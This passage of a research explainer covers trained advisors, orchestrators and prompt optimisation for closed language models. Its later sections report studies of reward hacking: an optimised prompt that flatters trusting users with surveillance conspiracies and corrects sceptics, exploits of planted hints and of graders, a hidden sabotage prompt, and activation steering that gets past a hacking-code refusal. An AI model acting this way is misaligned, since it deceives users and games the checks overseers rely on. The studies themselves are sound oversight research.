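A successful repair in 20 steps earns 0.75, and one in 30 steps earns 0.625. Any success earns more than 0.5, so a slow repair always earns more than a quick failure. An attempt that reaches 40 steps counts as a failure.

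One variant lets the closed model choose when to request advice. This should in principle save calls, since the model could request advice only when it was stuck, but the strongest models hardly ever requested it. Training could not correct this because the behavior came from the closed model's weights, and the training loop updates only the advisor's.

### What the training costs

For a task with 200 examples, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per example, the two-step version requires

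200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000

calls to the closed model. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, which was more than they could spend. A multi-turn task needs many more calls. The repair experiment had 56 problems and 30 passes, so with groups of eight it would involve 13,440 attempts, each with up to 40 actions by the closed model.

The researchers trained advisors with cheap closed models such as GPT-4o mini, then attached the advisors to GPT-5 and other stronger models, which often improved too. The training scores measure only how the advice affected the cheap model, so an operator who switches to another model needs new measurements.

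### Which piece of advice deserves the credit?

In a long task, the advisor may write a dozen notes before it receives any reward. GRPO then gives every word of every note the same advantage. If one note makes the task succeed, training reinforces the useless notes just as much, and if one mistake makes it fail, training discourages the good advice too. Comparing many attempts eventually separates good notes from bad ones, but slowly. The reward also doesn't show what a better note would have been.

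Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (a different Agrawal from the one behind GEPA) addressed this in September 2026 with a method called AdviSD. Their advisor, built on Qwen3 8B, can speak before every response of the closed model or abstain. In their flight-booking example, the closed model searches for flights reliably without help but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when it books. If a booking fails for this reason, a model that reviews the attempt might propose two corrections: look up the passenger before booking, and give more detailed advice about the earlier flight search. Both are sensible, but only the first deals with the error. The second would train the advisor to explain something the closed model already does well. Because the same weights produce all the advisor's advice, that training could also change what the advisor writes in other situations.

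AdviSD is meant to learn from corrections like the first and discard those like the second. It runs ordinary GRPO on every attempt and adds three operations for attempts that scored below the maximum.

**Proposing corrections.** A reflection model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reads the whole attempt and flags up to five decisions where the advice was wrong, missing or unnecessary. For each one, it explains what the advisor should have done, using only information available at that point.

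**Scoring the recorded response.** For each flagged piece of advice, the program takes the response that the closed model actually gave. It then measures how well the advisor, acting as a predictor, would have predicted that response with the advice in the prompt and without it:

*c* = (1/*T*) Σ [ log π( *y*_t | with advice ) − log π( *y*_t | without advice ) ]

The sum runs over the *T* tokens of the response, and each prediction also depends on the tokens before it. If the response was an ordinary flight search that the advisor would have predicted without the advice, *c* is close to zero and AdviSD discards the correction. If the advice was to book at once and the response booked with a guessed identifier, the advice probably made that response much easier to predict, and AdviSD keeps the correction.

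Before training, the program runs the same calculation on advice from other tasks and sets the threshold so that about 95% of the results fall at or below it. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the closed model, the threshold was 0.41. To pass, the advice had to make each token of the response, on average, about 1.5 times as likely or about two thirds as likely, because AdviSD ignores the sign of *c*. When the advisor abstains, the two prompts are identical and *c* is always zero, so corrections for missing advice skip this test.

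The advisor learns from the selected decisions through *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the advisor itself. The copy reads the situation together with the reflection model's feedback. The advisor sees only the situation and learns to match the copy's probabilities for each next word. With the feedback, the copy might put a high probability on advice to look up the passenger. Training then moves the advisor towards giving that advice without feedback, which it won't have when it deals with real customers.

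A simple mathematical model in the paper shows why useless corrections can do harm. An advisor chooses between two pieces of advice. In half of all situations, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 10%. In the other half, each succeeds 50% of the time. After a failure, a teacher recommends one of the two. In the first half of situations it recommends the better advice 80% of the time, and in the other half it recommends each equally often. As the advisor improves, it fails less often in the first half but just as often in the other, so a growing share of the corrections are uninformative. If the advisor learns from every correction, and from no other signal, it ends up choosing the better advice only 65% of the time. If it keeps the uninformative corrections a quarter as often as the others, it reaches 73%.

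The model assumes that the teacher never changes and that the program can tell the two kinds of situation apart. AdviSD's teacher changes with the advisor, and *c* is only a guess at which situation applies. It depends on an eight-billion-weight model's predictions of what Gemini or Claude would write, and does not show what either would have done without the advice. Finding that out would take another call to the closed model, which AdviSD is designed to avoid. The score also concerns the advice the advisor gave, not the proposed replacement. If the original advice was too vague to have any effect, AdviSD may discard a correction that would have made a difference. In the experiments, the method still worked better than choosing the same number of corrections at random.

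In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of decisions on which the advisor abstained rose from 24% in the first 20 updates to 44% in the last 100. In one recorded conversation with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the advisor wrote six notes and abstained seven times. The customer wanted to fly from Chicago to Los Angeles and was flexible about the class, within a budget of $1,500. Economy cost $180. Without an advisor, Gemini asked which class the customer preferred and never made the booking. With the advisor, it received a note that named the booking tool, filled in each value and suggested economy, and it booked the flight. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues picked this case by hand from 16 tasks, and Gemini passed 13 of those both with and without the advisor.

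### Writing instructions for several closed models

The Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is an orchestrator in the sense of the opening section. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights to distribute work among other models. Its *workers* included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are closed, along with several open models. For each question the Conductor reasons in text and then writes a plan of up to five steps in the form of three lists:

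- the worker that will carry out each step;
- the instruction for that worker;
- the earlier steps whose instructions and results the worker will see.

In one example, the task is to write a program that counts certain sections of a list of numbers. The Conductor assigns model 2 to devise an efficient method and model 0 to write it in Python. The third list gives model 2 no earlier material and model 0 everything that came before. The Conductor could have left model 0's entry empty to have it work independently, which is useful when a plan calls for comparing two separate attempts.

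A program carries out the plan and scores only the last worker's output. The reward is 0 if the program cannot read the lists, 0.5 if the plan runs but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Suppose four plans earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.354, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. This makes the unreadable plan less likely and the correct one more likely, and does not push the two wrong ones either way. Once the Conductor always writes readable lists, giving wrong answers 0.5 instead of 0 has no effect, because rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

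Training used 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and lasted 200 updates of 256 samples each. That makes 51,200 plans if each sample was one plan. The trained Conductor averaged three steps per plan, and at that rate the workers would have received about 150,000 calls. Nielsen and colleagues left out the KL term, so the objective did not penalise the Conductor for moving away from its original wording.

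Early in training, the Conductor wrote reasonable instructions but rarely had its workers cooperate. Later it began to assign one worker to plan and another to check the result, and to ask workers to share their reasoning. It also learned to match the length of the plan to the task, even though training did not reward shorter plans. It typically used one or two steps for factual multiple-choice questions and three or four for difficult programming problems. The trained Conductor scored higher than any of its workers alone. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the company's commercial Fugu service builds on this research.

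Nielsen and colleagues then trained the Conductor further in two shorter rounds. In one, they offered it a random subset of workers for each question, so that it could adapt when a customer allows only certain models. In the other, they let it name itself as a worker. When it does, it reads its earlier plan and the resulting answer, then either accepts the answer or writes a new plan, up to a fixed number of times.

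The credit problem remains, since one reward covers the whole plan. A correct answer reinforces the choice of workers, the wording of every instruction and the decisions about what each one sees, whether or not each helped. Nielsen and colleagues offer some evidence that the wording itself matters. They trained a second, smaller Conductor with three billion weights, which settled on the same mix of workers as the larger one but scored lower on programming problems. After reading both models' instructions, they attribute the gap to the larger model's better instructions. They did not swap the instructions while keeping the rest of the plan fixed, so differences in the number or order of steps may explain part of the gap.

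## How much do trained advisors improve a closed model, and when do they fail?

Trained advisors help most when the closed model lacks knowledge that the reward can teach the advisor. Asawa and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a language with very little written text for a model to learn from. GPT-4o mini translated Kalamang sentences into English, using known translations of some of the words and phrases in each one. The reward was *chrF*, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale where a perfect match scores 100.

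After training on 200 sentences, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score on 50 new sentences from 33.1 to 45.8. A human expert scored 51.6. GEPA, the prompt search described earlier, could use the reward just as often but scored 33.0. A fixed prompt has little room for vocabulary and grammar, which probably explains much of the gap between GEPA and the advisor.

The results for taxes and software repair were less one-sided:

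| Task | Steered model | Alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang, chrF (50 test sentences) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Taxes, correct figures (25 test cases) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software repair, problems solved (49 test problems) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Software repair, average steps (same problems) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

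The tax experiment used the easiest level of its benchmark, with 75 cases for training. A gain of 12 points is three more correct figures across the 25 test cases. The tax percentages are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests the researchers ran each case five times. Repeated runs average out the model's randomness, but they don't show how the advisor would do with clients unlike those 25. GEPA reached 58.4%, also below what GPT-4.1 mini scored on its own.

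In software repair, the advisor improved speed but not the success rate. It learned to recommend searching the files for a relevant term instead of listing folder contents. Simply telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to work efficiently made no measurable difference. All the training and test problems came from one Python library, Tenacity, so the advisor might save fewer steps on other software.

### Preferences that nobody states

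The advisors did best at learning what individual users wanted, as with the review lengths in the previous section. In a second task, each reader secretly preferred a certain reading level, and 99.6% of the reviews matched it, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The third task was to write worked solutions to maths problems for students who differed in whether they liked questions addressed to the reader and whether they liked to see several methods. The average reward on this task was 0.948.

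In these tasks, GEPA and a method that writes a profile of each user from sample outputs barely improved on the unoptimised model. This is unsurprising for GEPA, which uses one text for people who want opposite things. But the advisors also beat a prompt that listed everyone's true preferences. In a larger test of review length, with 100 readers and ten training examples for each, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with a trained advisor.

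That comparison makes the advisor look more necessary than it is. Once a firm knows that Matei wants ten-word reviews, ordinary software can insert that one fact into the prompt whenever Matei asks for a review. The list performed badly because it made the model find the right entry among the others. An advisor is more useful before the firm knows the preferences, because it can learn them from scores alone.

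### Moving an advisor to a stronger model

Asawa and colleagues measured how well the advisors they had trained on cheap models worked with stronger ones, including models from other companies:

| Task | Model used in training | New model | Alone | With the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Taxes | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
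| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Repair steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Repair steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 |

Every model in the table improved, but some gains were small. On Kalamang, the advisor added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini but only 1.6 to GPT-5, which already scored close to the human expert. Most of the advice was apparently redundant for GPT-5. GPT-5 also needed only about eight steps per repair without advice, so the advisor could save few steps.

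Some of the paper's headline figures are relative improvements, which are larger than the gains in percentage points. The preprint of February 2026 reports that the advisor improved GPT-5's performance on taxes by 71%, a rise of 22.4 percentage points. GPT-5 did much worse on this task than the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, for reasons that Asawa and colleagues could not explain. Even with the advisor, it scored below GPT-4.1 mini without one, so a firm would have gained more by changing models. The 27.4% improvement reported for GPT-5.2 is a rise of 18.4 points, or between four and five of the 25 cases.

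The abstract also reports that the advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%. But that model's average fell from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a cut of only 17%. The 24.6% figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 19.1 steps to 14.4.

### AdviSD on tasks with tools

Agrawal, Cui and colleagues ran larger tests of AdviSD, the method that adds selected corrections to ordinary GRPO training. BFCL-v3 is a benchmark of conversations in which a model has to use software tools, such as the flight-booking example in the previous section. The test set had 320 tasks. In three quarters of them, the benchmark made the task harder by leaving out a tool, leaving out some information or adding a lot of extra text. The researchers trained each advisor three times from scratch and averaged the results. These are the percentages of tasks completed correctly:

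| Set-up | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Fixed prompt from GEPA | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3 8B as advisor | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The closed model as its own advisor | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 8B trained with GRPO | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3 8B trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The closed model's score as its own advisor shows how much a second look helps without any training. Advising itself raised Claude's score by 5.5 points, more than the advisor trained with GRPO did. On tasks with missing information, Claude scored 62.1% as its own advisor and 59.2% with AdviSD. A firm that can make an extra call to the closed model before every response should try this before it trains an advisor.

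Most of AdviSD's advantage over GRPO comes from the rule that selects corrections. When the advisor learned from every correction, the scores were only 62.7% with Gemini and 59.7% with Claude. The comparison with GEPA is less even, because each prompt search had 8,192 task attempts while each advisor trained on 12,800. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the amount of computation.

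The second benchmark, EnvScaler, gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. On its 200 test tasks, AdviSD raised Gemini's score from 75.7 to 84.8, compared with 79.7 for GRPO and 76.0 for GEPA. With Claude, AdviSD reached 84.6 and GRPO 80.7.

Generating advice before each response also takes time. In the flight-booking conversation, Gemini made nine tool calls with the advisor and 14 without it, but the advised run was no faster.

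### The Conductor and its workers

The Conductor, which writes instructions for several worker models at once, is worth using only if it beats the best of them. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with its workers on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They gave every model its full reasoning budget and used each worker's best recorded score, including scores from public leaderboards. The Conductor averaged 77.27%, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, the strongest worker overall.

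No worker was best on every benchmark, however. An operator who picked the best worker for each one would have averaged about 75.8%, 1.5 points below the Conductor. Some of the individual margins were tiny. On AIME25, a competition with 30 questions, the Conductor scored 93.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.8%, a gap of less than one question. The margin was clearer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where the Conductor scored 87.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8%, a gap of about five questions.

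The gains were much larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited each worker's output to 4,096 tokens and reduced its reasoning to the minimum, the conditions under which they had trained the Conductor. Over four benchmarks it averaged 72.35%:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single worker | 64.14% |
| GPT-5, revising its answer up to five times | 64.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five times the output limit | 67.60% |
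| Mixture-of-Agents, the best rival system that combines models | 62.13% |
| Conductor | 72.35% |

With these limits, the Conductor beat the best worker on AIME25 by 20 points, compared with 2.5 without them. Its plans probably restore some of the reasoning that the limits remove, since each step lets a worker write again. An operator who already pays for full reasoning can expect a gain closer to 2.5 points.

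The paper's cost figures put the Conductor at 2.4 cents per question, compared with about 1.3 for MasRouter and 4.9 for Mixture-of-Agents. MasRouter is therefore cheaper than the Conductor, although RouterDC, which sends each question to one suitable model, is the only rival described as cheaper in the paper's text. The Conductor scored 15 points higher than MasRouter, so it may well be worth the extra cent.

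After the extra training on random subsets of workers, the Conductor could also work with only the open models, which it had rarely used before. Using only these, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the tight limits. The version that can review its own plans raised the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8% to 40.0%, partly by moving work away from GPT-5, which had done unexpectedly badly there.

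### Where advice does not help

An untrained advisor can make a closed model perform worse. It lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on the tax cases by nearly 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate at software repair by almost nine. In the AdviSD tests, advice from an untrained Qwen3 8B lowered both closed models' averages on both benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. Closed models evidently follow some bad advice from a much weaker model, even when, as in the tax test, the advisor only comments on a draft.

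Training doesn't always produce a useful advisor. An advisor trained for GPT-4o mini did not significantly improve its score on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to frontier models already knowing so much mathematics that the advisor had nothing to add. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Giummarra and colleagues later used GEPA to raise two newer models' scores on the same benchmark by more than five points. Perhaps the advisor, with seven billion weights, was too weak at mathematics to find useful advice.

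When the weights are available, training them directly works better. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang, using an open model, Qwen2.5 7B, in place of a closed one. Qwen scored 31.17 before training, 38.98 with a trained three-billion-weight advisor, and 42.38 after reinforcement learning on its own weights. The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training stopped, and the advisor had fewer than half as many weights to train, so the gap is only a rough guide to how the two approaches compare.

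Training a model's weights for one task can damage its other abilities. An advisor avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged. Asawa and colleagues report no loss of performance on tasks an advisor wasn't trained for, but they checked only a few combinations of advisor and task. They tested two advisors on MATH-500 with GPT-4o mini, then a review-length advisor with a stronger model on MATH-500, Kalamang and one programming benchmark. The Kalamang test had only 50 sentences, so a small loss would be hard to detect.

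The AdviSD experiments are a broader test, with less reassuring results. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues took advisors trained on BFCL-v3 and tested them unchanged with Gemini and Claude on four other tool-use benchmarks, which together give nine scores for each model. Advisors trained with GRPO, the method Asawa and colleagues use, lowered eight of the 18 scores. Most of these losses were small, but Claude's score for airline customer service fell from 87.3% to 82.7%. AdviSD's advisors lowered only one score, and they raised the overall average by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. GEPA's prompts lowered all 18 scores.

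Because an advisor leaves the closed model's weights unchanged, a firm can remove a bad one and have its original model back at once. While the advisor is connected, though, it can harm the service by making the model worse at tasks the advisor wasn't trained on.

### When the provider replaces the closed model

An external component stays with its owner when the provider shuts down the closed model, unlike a fine-tuned version of that model. But it may not suit the replacement, because it was trained around the old model's strengths and mistakes.

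The transfers by Asawa and colleagues come closest to testing such an upgrade, because most of them went from an older or cheaper model to a newer one. They suggest that an advisor will often remain useful, but will help less if the new model has already learned what the advisor teaches. On two of the three preference tasks, the advisors also did somewhat worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o mini, whose responses they had learned to control more exactly.

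Agrawal, Cui and colleagues also moved advisors from newer models back to older ones in the same family, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In two further tests, they exchanged advisors between the current Gemini and Claude models. AdviSD had the highest scores in all four cases, and in the exchange it beat transferred GRPO advisors by 3.1 points in each direction. But the exchanged advisors did worse than advisors trained for the model they were advising.

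Other studies have moved fixed prompts between models, with mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a system prompt for each of 11 models to judge whether a statement follows from a passage, then tried each prompt on the other ten. Most transfers had no effect or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved performance on chess puzzles, 16 made it worse and two changed nothing. One prompt developed on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

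A prompt optimised for one model can also fail on a closely related one. *AEGIS* (2025) optimised a prompt on GPT-4.1 mini for detecting malicious instructions hidden in text. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 mini caught 84% of the attacks, but the smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught only 15%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98%, partly because it had already caught 62% with the starting prompt. A firm that switched from GPT-4.1 mini to the cheaper nano would lose most of its protection.

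Very short prompts may be riskier to move from one model to another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts for each of six models to the minimum that still worked. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one made for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on the other five. The order of the worked examples in a prompt can matter too. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which the same order gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another.

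Optimising a prompt again after moving it to a new model can make it worse. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) moved prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, where they beat the default prompts by 1.3% to 3.3%. Further optimisation on GPT-4o often erased that gain because early corrections overwrote instructions that were still useful. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in which the old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither automatic nor manual rewriting clearly improved on it. Some automatic rewrites reduced errors only by making the model decline to answer more often.

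These results are easier to reconcile if trained components help in two ways. Some supply facts that no model has, such as Matei's preferred length, and remain useful after an upgrade. Others, like the rule for short answers that helped the wordy GPT-4.1 mini so much on HotpotQA, correct a habit of one model and don't help a new model without that habit. Most components probably do some of both, and a good score on the old model doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

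An unchanged average does not show that an upgrade went well. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, replacing models' ordinary prompts with transferred ones changed about 10% of their answers, while the average barely moved. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications whose models were withdrawn, cites similar evidence that overall benchmark scores hide new errors on individual items. A tax firm could see the same share of correct figures before and after an update, even though some clients now get wrong figures where they used to get correct ones.

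## Can people understand the instructions that training produces?

The tax firm can store every prompt and piece of advice it sends to the closed model. How much these records help depends on *legibility*, which is how well a person can tell from reading an instruction what behaviour it produces. An instruction in clear English can still have an effect that no reader would guess, and a string of nonsense can work much like a clear instruction.

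### The case for learning in text

When reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whatever the model has learned is stored somewhere among billions of numbers. Optimising a fixed prompt leaves the weights unchanged and only adds a text, *a*, to the model's input, which turns *M*(*y* | *x*) into *M*(*y* | *x*, *a*). Any systematic difference in behaviour must therefore come from *a*, and deleting it restores the original behaviour.

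Unlike with weights, people can also read a prompt before the service launches, delete one rule and keep the others, or return to last month's version. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a reviewer can more easily spot copied examples, instructions to use outside tools, and changes to the required answer format.

Biddulph and Carroll developed and tested this argument in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a preprint updated in June 2026. They compare prompts with a model's written chain of thought, which overseers often read for signs of trouble. A model sometimes answers without writing a chain of thought, or writes one that makes no sense to a reader. It can also make a simple decision in one pass through its layers without writing it down. The model writes its reasoning only when it is given a task, so nobody can read in advance how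 it will handle a rare case. An overseer who finds a bad strategy in the reasoning still has no direct way to remove it.

Another argument, from a reader of their post, is that training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, but prompt search creates no such incentive because the text must be accurate to raise the score. This is persuasive if the text works because of its meaning, though some of the unreadable prompts described below work very well.

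### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward. The flaw encouraged *reward hacking*, which means raising the score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended task.

| Task | What the model had to do | How it could exploit the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions | Choose the wrong answer suggested by a planted hint, which half the questions contained |
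| Targeted sycophancy | Respond to people with false or speculative ideas | Agree with people who had trusted AI advice in the past, and correct only the sceptical ones |
| Word chains | Link words through common phrases, as in rock, roll and dice, then criticise the result | Insist that every link was sound, because the model that graded the chain also read the criticism |

They used GEPA, the prompt search described earlier, to optimise a system prompt for each task, and separately trained models with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They then checked whether the optimised prompts described the hacking and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chains of thought. To keep the comparison fair, they examined prompts and trained models across a range of hacking rates.

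Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking. On all three tasks, trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

Biddulph and Carroll make clear that their choice of tasks favoured the prompts, because they picked tasks in which a model can hack without planning. A model needs no plan to follow a hint, but it usually needs one to cheat on a programming task, and that plan tends to appear in the chain of thought. Prompts may therefore have a smaller advantage over chains of thought in programming.

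### The sycophancy prompt before and after editing

The optimised prompt for the sycophancy task reads like a staff manual. It instructs the model to classify the person as a sceptic or a believer based on their past conversations. Sceptics consult doctors or lawyers and check what they hear. The prompt instructs the model to tell them that their suspicion comes from stress or a mistake in thinking. Believers act on AI advice without checking it, and the prompt instructs the model to confirm and support their suspicions with talk of covert surveillance or quantum technology.

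The rest of the prompt covers presentation. It specifies bold type, no headings, a serious and sympathetic tone, and a fixed order of greeting, verdict, explanation and advice. In the sample replies, a sceptic who fears that some tiles are tracking them is told about the brain's tendency to find patterns in noise, while a believer gets advice on signal-blocking pouches.

Anyone who reads this prompt can see the whole scheme. The trained models' chains of thought revealed much less. They only sometimes showed that the model didn't believe the person's idea, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting people differently.

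Biddulph and Carroll then shortened the prompt with an automatic method that removes whatever doesn't contribute to the reward. This removed most of the rules on presentation and left the sorting rule and a short guide to answering each group.

The next step, *prompt sanitisation*, removes the parts of a prompt that call for unwanted behaviour and keeps the rest. In this case, it removed the sorting rule and all the guidance for believers. The remaining prompt tells the model to say there is no scientific evidence for the idea, to explain it by psychology, stress or fatigue, and to suggest professional help such as therapy. Everyone now gets the answer that only sceptics got before. Biddulph and Carroll shortened and sanitised the same prompt in this way only for this illustration, not in their experiments.

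In the experiments, a language model sanitised the prompts. Afterwards, the flawed reward and the rate of hacking generally fell, while a separate score for what the researchers wanted rose. The prompts had evidently contained useful advice along with the exploits. Since each search produces a single prompt, Biddulph and Carroll expect a person could inspect and edit it by hand.

But even the sanitised prompt could cause trouble outside the experiment. Everyone in the task had a false or speculative idea, so an instruction to always deny the evidence worked well. Someone who had correctly worked out that their landlord was filming them would get the same denial and suggestion of therapy. A reviewer could spot this risk by reading the prompt, but only if they thought of such a person.

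### What an optimised prompt leaves out

In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. They partly closed the gap by showing GEPA examples of responses from a model trained on the same task. This helped even without the trained model's chain of thought. An operator might therefore use the technique to turn some of what an open model has learned into readable instructions for a closed one.

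*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives more direct evidence that prompts cannot produce every behaviour. The researchers changed a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, and then looked for prompts that would have the same effect. In one example, the altered Llama 3.1 8B responded to a request for a hacking program that it would normally refuse. The best prompt GEPA found was a request for plausible-looking code, which the unaltered model refused.

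They also tried soft prompts, the optimised vectors from the opening section, in lengths from 1 to 15. These failed too, and the best one in this example produced only a fragment of networking code. When the researchers converted its vectors into real tokens, they got two words of Czech, and the model refused again. This is a hard test for any prompt because developers train models to refuse such requests however people phrase them. Still, a customer who insists on readable instructions may have to give up some of the control that access to the weights would allow.

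An optimised prompt also contains only what the search added. If the closed model already exploits a reward without being asked, adding an instruction to do so gains nothing. This happened in an early version of the word-chain task. The user's request asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment, but the model often wrote no criticism, even before optimisation. Biddulph and Carroll had to change the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid before the task could show what the reward encouraged.

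This is a serious limitation for a closed model. Its provider has already trained it on rewards that the customer never sees, and any bad habits from that training can remain even when the optimised prompt looks clean. Repeating the search will not uncover those habits. But as another reader of the post suggested, if several searches from different random starting points keep finding the same strategy, the reward used in the search probably encourages it.

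### Clear sentences with unexpected effects

Sanitisation sometimes left phrases that still caused hacking, though less than before. One described the model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. Some hinted questions contained a fake script that appeared to mark a particular answer as correct, and the model copied that answer more often when its prompt included this phrase. In the sycophancy task, an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse people's suspicions. Examples of hacking could also cause it without any explicit rule.

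Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably notice such phrases. This seems likely if the person has just read the full prompt, with its rule about believers, but someone who sees only the sanitised version has much less reason to worry about a preference for technical words.

The sabotage prompt that Agrawal and colleagues found with GEPA is harder to catch. They required the prompt to keep all the information needed for the task and not contradict any of it, so a reviewer who checked the instructions for errors would find nothing wrong. The reviewer also couldn't tell from the added trivia about honey and dolphins that accuracy would collapse.

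People can also understand a prompt's wording and still misread what an improved score means. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The judge checked whether the system's reasons for its findings matched the expected ones, and the new prompt used terms the judge tended to reward. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. A reviewer could easily have taken the new wording for a harmless style guide.

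In another incident, incorrect labels in the data led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. Nobody can find a deleted rule by reading only the final prompt, so a reviewer also needs the earlier version. Comparing the two versions still doesn't show why a rule appeared or disappeared. Liu, Xia and colleagues criticise GEPA for this because its search does not label each change with the problem it was meant to solve.

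The size of a change to a prompt is a poor guide to its importance. Wahi points out that one new line can alter behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do almost nothing. For example, Liu, Xia and colleagues repaired an arithmetic prompt by swapping two output fields, though the prompt was just as easy to read before the repair as after it.

### Prompts that nobody can read

Other search methods produce text that isn't language. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small layer inside distilGPT-2, a compact language model, to choose a prompt one token at a time. For classification, the prompts were two or five tokens long. The steered model, RoBERTa-large, received a text such as a review, followed by the prompt and a blank. It classified the text by filling the blank with a word such as "great" or "terrible".

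The reward depended on the gap between the probability of the correct label *c* and that of its strongest rival:

gap = *P*(*c*) − max *P*(*c*′), over all labels *c*′ other than *c*

The gap is positive when the classification is correct, and the reward multiplies a positive gap by a large number. The reward has no term for grammar or sense. The resulting prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, but the five-token ones beat hand-written prompts on every dataset in the main comparison. They also kept much of their effect when the researchers moved them to other models.

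This search needed neither the steered model's weights nor its gradients, but the classification reward used the model's label probabilities, which many providers now withhold. Deng and colleagues list interpretability among their method's advantages, apparently because its prompts consist of real tokens instead of arbitrary vectors.

RoBERTa dates from 2019, before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unreadable prompts that also work on models with such training. They began with an ordinary prompt *a*\* and had Vicuna 7B, an open model, write 100 responses to it. Next, they asked GPT-4 to guess what prompt could have produced those responses. Starting from this guess, an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient swapped individual tokens to make the 100 responses as probable as possible:

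max over *a* of Σ log *M*( *d*ᵢ | *a* ), where *d*ᵢ are the responses to *a*\*

The finished prompt is an "evil twin" of the original if it produces similar responses but makes no sense to people. To measure the similarity, Melamed and colleagues used the KL divergence:

*D*(*a*\*, *a*) = E[ log *M*( *d* | *a*\* ) − log *M*( *d* | *a* ) ]

The average runs over responses *d* to the original prompt, and *D* is zero when the two prompts lead to exactly the same probabilities. For a prompt asking for two ways to aerate soil, GPT-4's guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", had a divergence of only 3.7. The twin is partly readable. It contains the English for "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two", a detail that GPT-4's guess missed. Over 100 prompts, the twin had a lower divergence than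 GPT-4's guess 92% of the time.

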